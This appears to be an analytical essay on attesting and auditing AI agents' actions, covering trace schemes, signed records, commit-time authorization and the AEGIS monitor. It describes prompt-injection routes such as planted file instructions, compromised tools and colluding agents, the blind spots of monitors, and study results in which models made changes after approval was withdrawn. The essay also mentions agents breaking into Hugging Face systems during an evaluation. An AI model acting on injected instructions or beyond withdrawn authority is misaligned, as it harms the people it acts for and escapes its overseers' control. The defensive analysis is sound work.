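Mobile agents in the 1990s ran on strangers' computers, so their owners needed evidence of what happened there. In *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998), each host keeps a trace, which lists the program statements it executed for the agent and every value that came from outside the program, such as a fare. The host signs a hash of the trace and of the agent's resulting state. If the owner later suspects cheating, she asks for the full trace, checks it against the signed hash, and reruns the program with the recorded values. If the rerun ends in a different state, the host tampered with the agent, and the host's signature is evidence against it.

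This catches a case that state appraisal missed. When an airline adds 20% to its rival's recorded fare, the agent's data still looks normal, but the owner's copy has the original fare. If the airline lies about its own fare, however, the trace records the false fare as an outside value, and the owner's copy reproduces it.

The owner also checks nothing until she becomes suspicious. Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, modified the scheme to compare the agent's state with one produced by an honest host. Tan and Moreau (2002), in *Certificates for Mobile Code Security*, assigned the checking to a trusted server, which examines the traces on behalf of whoever launched the agent and issues a certificate.

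All of this depends on a program doing the same thing when someone reruns it with the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random. Sokolov points out that to reproduce an answer, an outsider would need the state of the random number generator as well as the model's settings. Even that works only with the same numerical software and hardware, because processors that add numbers in a different order round them differently. If the hospital reran its agent on the altered price list and got an order for 400 boxes, that would not show that anyone falsified the first run.

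### Control-flow attestation

Another approach is to record the route a program takes through its own code. *C-FLAT*, by Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), does this for small devices. The verifier first maps the program as blocks of instructions joined by branches and calculates a hash for each legitimate route. It then sends the device a nonce. As the program runs, a protected component updates a hash at every branch,

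$$H_i = H(H_{i-1}, N_i)$$

where $N_i$ identifies the block the program is leaving. At the end, the component signs the final hash together with the nonce. An attacker who exploits a memory bug to make the program jump somewhere it shouldn't produces a hash that the verifier doesn't recognize, even though the program file is unaltered.

Loops complicate this because each number of iterations would give a different final hash. C-FLAT therefore hashes each path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it.

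Abera and colleagues tried the system on a syringe pump, which dispenses measured amounts of fluid. Its program had 13,000 instructions and 20 loops. The final hash was the same whatever the dose, because the dose determines only how many times one loop runs. A verifier can work out the dose given from the loop count, but needs another source for the intended dose.

C-FLAT can also reveal an attack that changes a variable to send the program down a legitimate but unexpected route, such as the one for logged-in users. But it misses attacks that change only which data the program handles. If a program normally sends a buffer's contents over the network and an attacker points it at a private key instead, the program still follows the same route. Abera and colleagues left such attacks out of scope.

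Prompt injection resembles the attack they left out. To produce each word fragment, a language model multiplies its input by the same tables of numbers in nearly the same order, whatever the text is about. Deciding to order 550 boxes instead of 400 changes the values it computes but barely changes the sequence of steps. Some models do send different fragments through different parts of the network, and a longer answer repeats the main loop more often, but a verifier can't work out from either what the answer means. The harness, by contrast, is an ordinary program with branches, so control-flow attestation could confirm that it ran its spending check before it called the ordering tool.

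### Signed records of actions

More recent schemes mostly record what passes between the model and the outside world. In Sokolov's action evidence package, the agent's own runtime records an identifier for each action, who or what authorized it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. It signs these records and chains them together so that later edits can be detected. Sokolov compares the result to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. He wants to attach hardware evidence to it, which he compares to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

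A reviewer would give each action two verdicts. The records and the policy determine whether the action was authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate. The hardware evidence determines whether the platform is attested, contested (the measurements don't match) or expired. Sokolov most wants to expose "authorized, contested", because the log looks clean but the machine is not the one the operator described. The second copy of the purchasing agent would get "authorized, attested", the best pair available, for its 550 boxes.

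*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that whoever hosts the agent is dishonest. It cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for money. Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its components, such as its model and tools, and the type of proof required for each. An output counts as the agent's only if it comes with proofs that match this document.

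For an agent that uses a model company's API, Grigor and colleagues recommend Web Proofs. An independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection and vouches for the transcript, and the host can hide secrets such as its API key before showing the transcript to anyone. The model company doesn't have to change anything. Notarized calls usually took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. For public data such as stock prices, a relay inside a TEE is often enough and adds less delay. They combined the two methods in an agent that makes trading decisions.

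With such proofs, the hospital could show that the model replied "550 boxes" to a particular text and that nobody in the purchasing office made up the reply. The text would include the altered price list, unless the hospital hid that part. But VET assumes that the model company and every other outside service behave as specified. It also doesn't stop a host from suppressing results, for example by running the agent ten times and showing only the run it likes. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim to authenticate an agent's outputs, and describe independence from the host as a goal they haven't reached.

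Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an attempt to standardize such records. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August (Linux Foundation, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links the hardware environment, the software, the policies in force, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used. The observer is software running in a TEE, and the signature ultimately depends on the processor. The format reuses the roles from RFC 9334 and an existing IETF token for attestation claims. According to the project's TRACE page, version 0.1 is a developer preview and may change incompatibly before version 1.0.

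### Checking authority as the action takes effect

A record made during a run helps in a later dispute, but the supplier would rather refuse a bad order in the first place. Suppose the purchasing officer approves an order for 400 boxes at 9:00, then finds a forgotten pallet and withdraws her approval at 9:01. The agent read the approval before she withdrew it, and places the order at 9:02. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which checks the approval and records the order in a single indivisible step, so that the approval can't be withdrawn between the two.

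He found 17 published security advisories for three agent products in which an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, the product did something different from what the user had approved, even though nothing had changed since.

Under commit-time authorization, an action needs a complete justification with up to five parts:

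- a grant that is still in force and names the exact action
- any facts the grant depends on, such as a version of the stock list
- proof that required earlier steps are finished
- a match between the request and the approved action
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work.

Different systems may supply these parts. Each one signs its statement together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. The identifier is necessary because statements can be true separately and misleading together. Suppose the officer gives approval 3 when the stock list is at version 7. The list moves to version 8, and she gives approval 4 for the new version but then withdraws it, while approval 3 remains in force. A system that checks each part separately finds a live approval (number 3) and a correct statement that the list is at version 8 (issued for number 4), and it lets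 the order through. Yet no live approval covers an order based on version 8. In symbols, the rule has to be that one justification $J$ satisfies every part $s$,

$$\exists J\ \forall s\ \ \mathrm{valid}(J, s)$$

and not just that every part is valid in some justification or other, $\forall s\ \exists J\ \mathrm{valid}(J, s)$. Santos-Grueiro checked his proofs of this and related properties with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

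The hospital keeps the approvals and the supplier keeps the orders, so neither can check both in a single step. In such cases, the hospital's approval service would issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact order. The supplier uses up the reservation in the same step that records the order. If the officer changes her mind after the reservation is issued, it stays valid until it expires, so the scheme shortens the check-to-use gap but doesn't eliminate it.

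*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also requires a check at the moment an action takes effect. It notes that withdrawing an approval can make a permit for one action out of date without changing the agent's general authority. Checking only the general authority would miss this.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would notice a withdrawn approval by themselves. The instructions for the 18 tasks allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change to a service that didn't check.

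| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. The "no signal" column is a little unfair to the models because they couldn't have discovered the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other runs, they could have discovered it with their tools, but most still went ahead more than half the time. The last column is more informative. Sonnet obeyed every notice but often didn't request the status, and only GPT requested it almost every time.

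Ordinary tests don't penalize an agent for acting after permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro used τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, and withdrew a customer's permission just before the agent changed the customer's account. The official scorer still gave full marks. The purchasing agent's test record could therefore include unauthorized actions counted as successes.

A service that checks at commit time refuses these changes regardless of what the agent concludes. The software that selects a justification added less than a millisecond of delay. The checking service can also stop the order for 550 boxes if the officer specifically approved 400. But if she approved any glove order up to $5,000, which she must do for the agent to work out the quantity, the approval service can derive a valid grant for 550.

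### Behavioral attestation and AEGIS

Behavioral attestation covers an agent's whole run instead of a single action. As the agent works, the attestation system produces signed evidence that the agent's observed actions stayed within stated limits. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system of this kind built for supercomputers, where many users share disks and processors. AEGIS is meant to detect authorized agents that have been hijacked, since their credentials pass every other check.

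1. Before the job starts, AEGIS draws up a profile of limits from the agent's task. These cover which files the agent may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the limits, choose a template, or have a language model infer them from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that nobody can swap in a looser one.
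2. A monitor on each computer watches the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It runs partly inside the operating system's kernel, using a Linux feature called eBPF.
3. Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of evidence with the list of accesses, the amounts of data and a hash of the agent's process state.
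4. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent reading a file shortly after another wrote it.
5. If the agent has broken a limit, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks on a real machine, with three trials of each. AEGIS detected all of them in every trial.

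| Route of the attack | Data sent out before detection (median) | Limits the agent broke |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a shared data file | 68 bytes | Forbidden files, unapproved address |
| Text left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 50 bytes | Network limits |
| A compromised tool | 519 bytes | Sensitive files, outgoing data |
| Two hijacked agents working together | 503 bytes | Forbidden files, data passed between agents |

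The median detection delay was about 500 milliseconds for each attack, mostly because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval and the evidence arrived when the interval ended. With a 10-second interval, the delay was 5 seconds. An attack at the start of an interval would take about twice as long to detect as one in the middle.

They also replayed the attacks in a controlled simulation, where they could switch off parts of AEGIS. The complete system detected all four. Without a filter that looks for known injection phrases, which AEGIS leaves off by default, it missed the compromised tool. Removing any one of three other checks also made it miss one attack, and a minimal policy with rules only about file paths caught none. Li and colleagues present limits on behavior as an alternative to looking for known bad patterns, but full coverage in this test needed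 both. On the real machine, however, the compromised tool did break limits on files and outgoing data.

Older defenses did worse on the same four recorded attacks. Monitoring outgoing data, auditing file access and strict isolation each detected two, and analyzing each agent's behavior separately detected none. But the same team designed the attacks and the limits, and repeating one attack three times provides little evidence about other attacks of its type.

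False alarms also matter, because AEGIS can kill a job that may have been running for days. It raised no alerts on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. By the rule of three, this still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action if the actions are independent. Actions within a workflow are probably related, and counting the six workflows instead raises the limit to 39%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out false alarms.

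Runtime overhead is small. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. Opening a file took 24% longer and reading one took 28% longer in tests that did nothing else, but few real programs only open and read files. In simulations with 500 agents, the overhead was about 4%.

### Missing rules and permitted misuse

Li and colleagues call the profile the primary limitation of their method. If the profile omits a resource or sets a boundary too loosely, nothing the agent does there counts as a violation. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee likewise excludes any fact the policy omits. A language model can draft the profile, but Li and colleagues want a person to review it when the stakes are high.

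*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries stricter limits, using a gate in the harness that records where data came from and checks it again before it leaves. The gate is meant for attacks made up entirely of ordinary steps, like the purchasing agent that looked up the stock and then told a supplier about it. But the gate refused at least one step in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. People often reuse text legitimately, and a hospital would soon switch the gate off if it stopped an agent from copying a product code into an order.

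Even a complete set of limits wouldn't prevent an agent from taking permitted actions for the wrong purpose. Suppose the hospital ran AEGIS on its purchasing agent. Both copies would open the same files, read the same website and connect to the same supplier. They would send their orders through an encrypted connection, so the monitor could measure how many bytes leave but not read the quantity ordered. Since 400 and 550 both have three digits, the byte counts could match too.

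AEGIS would do better at catching an agent that went looking for another department's credentials, as in the radiology key example, because the agent's task gives it no reason to open that file. Detection might still come too late. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS detects a violation after the first step and then contains it. This is useful against an attacker who needs several minutes to copy a database, but a purchase order is a single message, and the supplier may have accepted it before the next bundle of evidence is ready.

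### Who watches the observer

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler can be trusted. This assumption is reasonable for a supercomputing center that wants to protect itself from its users' agents. It is less reasonable for the glove supplier, because the hospital controls the kernel and has an interest in what the evidence shows.

Even a trustworthy monitor can miss some of what an agent does because of where it is placed. Zhang and colleagues note that a gate in the harness observes the call the model proposes, but the tool may then start other programs or contact remote services whose effects the gate never observes. A monitor in the kernel observes those programs but not what happens at the remote service. The service observes only its own part, not what came before it.

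It would help if the hospital ran the monitor in a TEE, because the supplier could then confirm that a known monitor had produced the evidence, much as a user of Proof-of-Guardrail confirms that a known filter ran. But an ordinary attestation shows only that the monitor was genuine when it started. Attestation during a run "remains largely undefined", according to the *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft specification that MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit research organization, has released for public review. The draft divides evidence into three layers. The bottom two cover the platform and the program image, and the third covers the running system, including the kernel and the memory of individual processes. If the third layer works, a supplier could detect tampering with a monitor after it started.

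### True records of false inputs

An honest monitor can still sign an accurate record of an agent acting on a false number. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) calls a version of this problem the source-integrity gap. Gopalakrishna built a system in which one agent proves to another that a private number satisfies a rule. For example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a $10 million cap without revealing the amount, $7.35 million. For a number of that size, the proof takes about 6 milliseconds to make and 1 to check. Requiring a proof is much better than asking the agent whether it kept to the limit, because a hijacked agent can falsely claim that it did but can't construct a valid proof of a false statement.

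The proof concerns a number that the agent has committed to, which is like sealing it in an envelope. The proof doesn't show that this number matches the one in the order database. An agent that commits to $7.35 million when the real order is for $12.5 million still gets a valid proof.

Gopalakrishna's remedy is to have a measured program in a TEE read the number from the database. The hardware's signed report contains a hash of the sealed number, and the proof is calculated using a hash of the report, so nobody can combine a genuine report with somebody else's proof. The data must reach the program over a connection encrypted all the way into the TEE. The program must also contain the key that identifies the real database, or the host computer could connect it to a fake one.

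He tested the design with a mock signing authority whose secret key anyone can calculate. The test showed that the steps work together and that the verifier rejects mismatched parts, but it did not show that the design would withstand an attacker who controls the platform.

With real hardware, the evidence would reach back only as far as the database. If a nurse enters 40 boxes of gloves in the stock list instead of 400, the hospital's agent can prove that the recorded stock is below the reorder level and buy gloves that nobody needs. The false minimum order is a harder case because the comparison website is a real source and did list 550, so an attestation that the agent read the page correctly would be true even though the figure is false.

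### The claims made for TRACE

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if TRACE is widely adopted, people will be able to control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". In support, OPAQUE cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force during a run.

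That argument is sound, and a signed record of the policy in force would be better evidence than a policy document on file. But the first half of Fulkerson's claim holds only if somebody has written the right policy and the software enforces it. The second half is true in a narrow sense. The project describes its record as evidence that an agent ran under a specific policy, in verified hardware, on data with a sensitivity label, using identified tools. Such a record would settle whether the hospital's agent used the approved ordering tool, as long as nobody has extracted the signing key from the processor.

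Infosecurity Magazine also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library within ten weeks. That suggests interest among developers, although automated systems often download the same library many times, and the count doesn't show whether the records have settled any dispute. Based on the project's description, accurate TRACE records for the two copies of the purchasing agent could list the same hardware, policy, data labels and tools.
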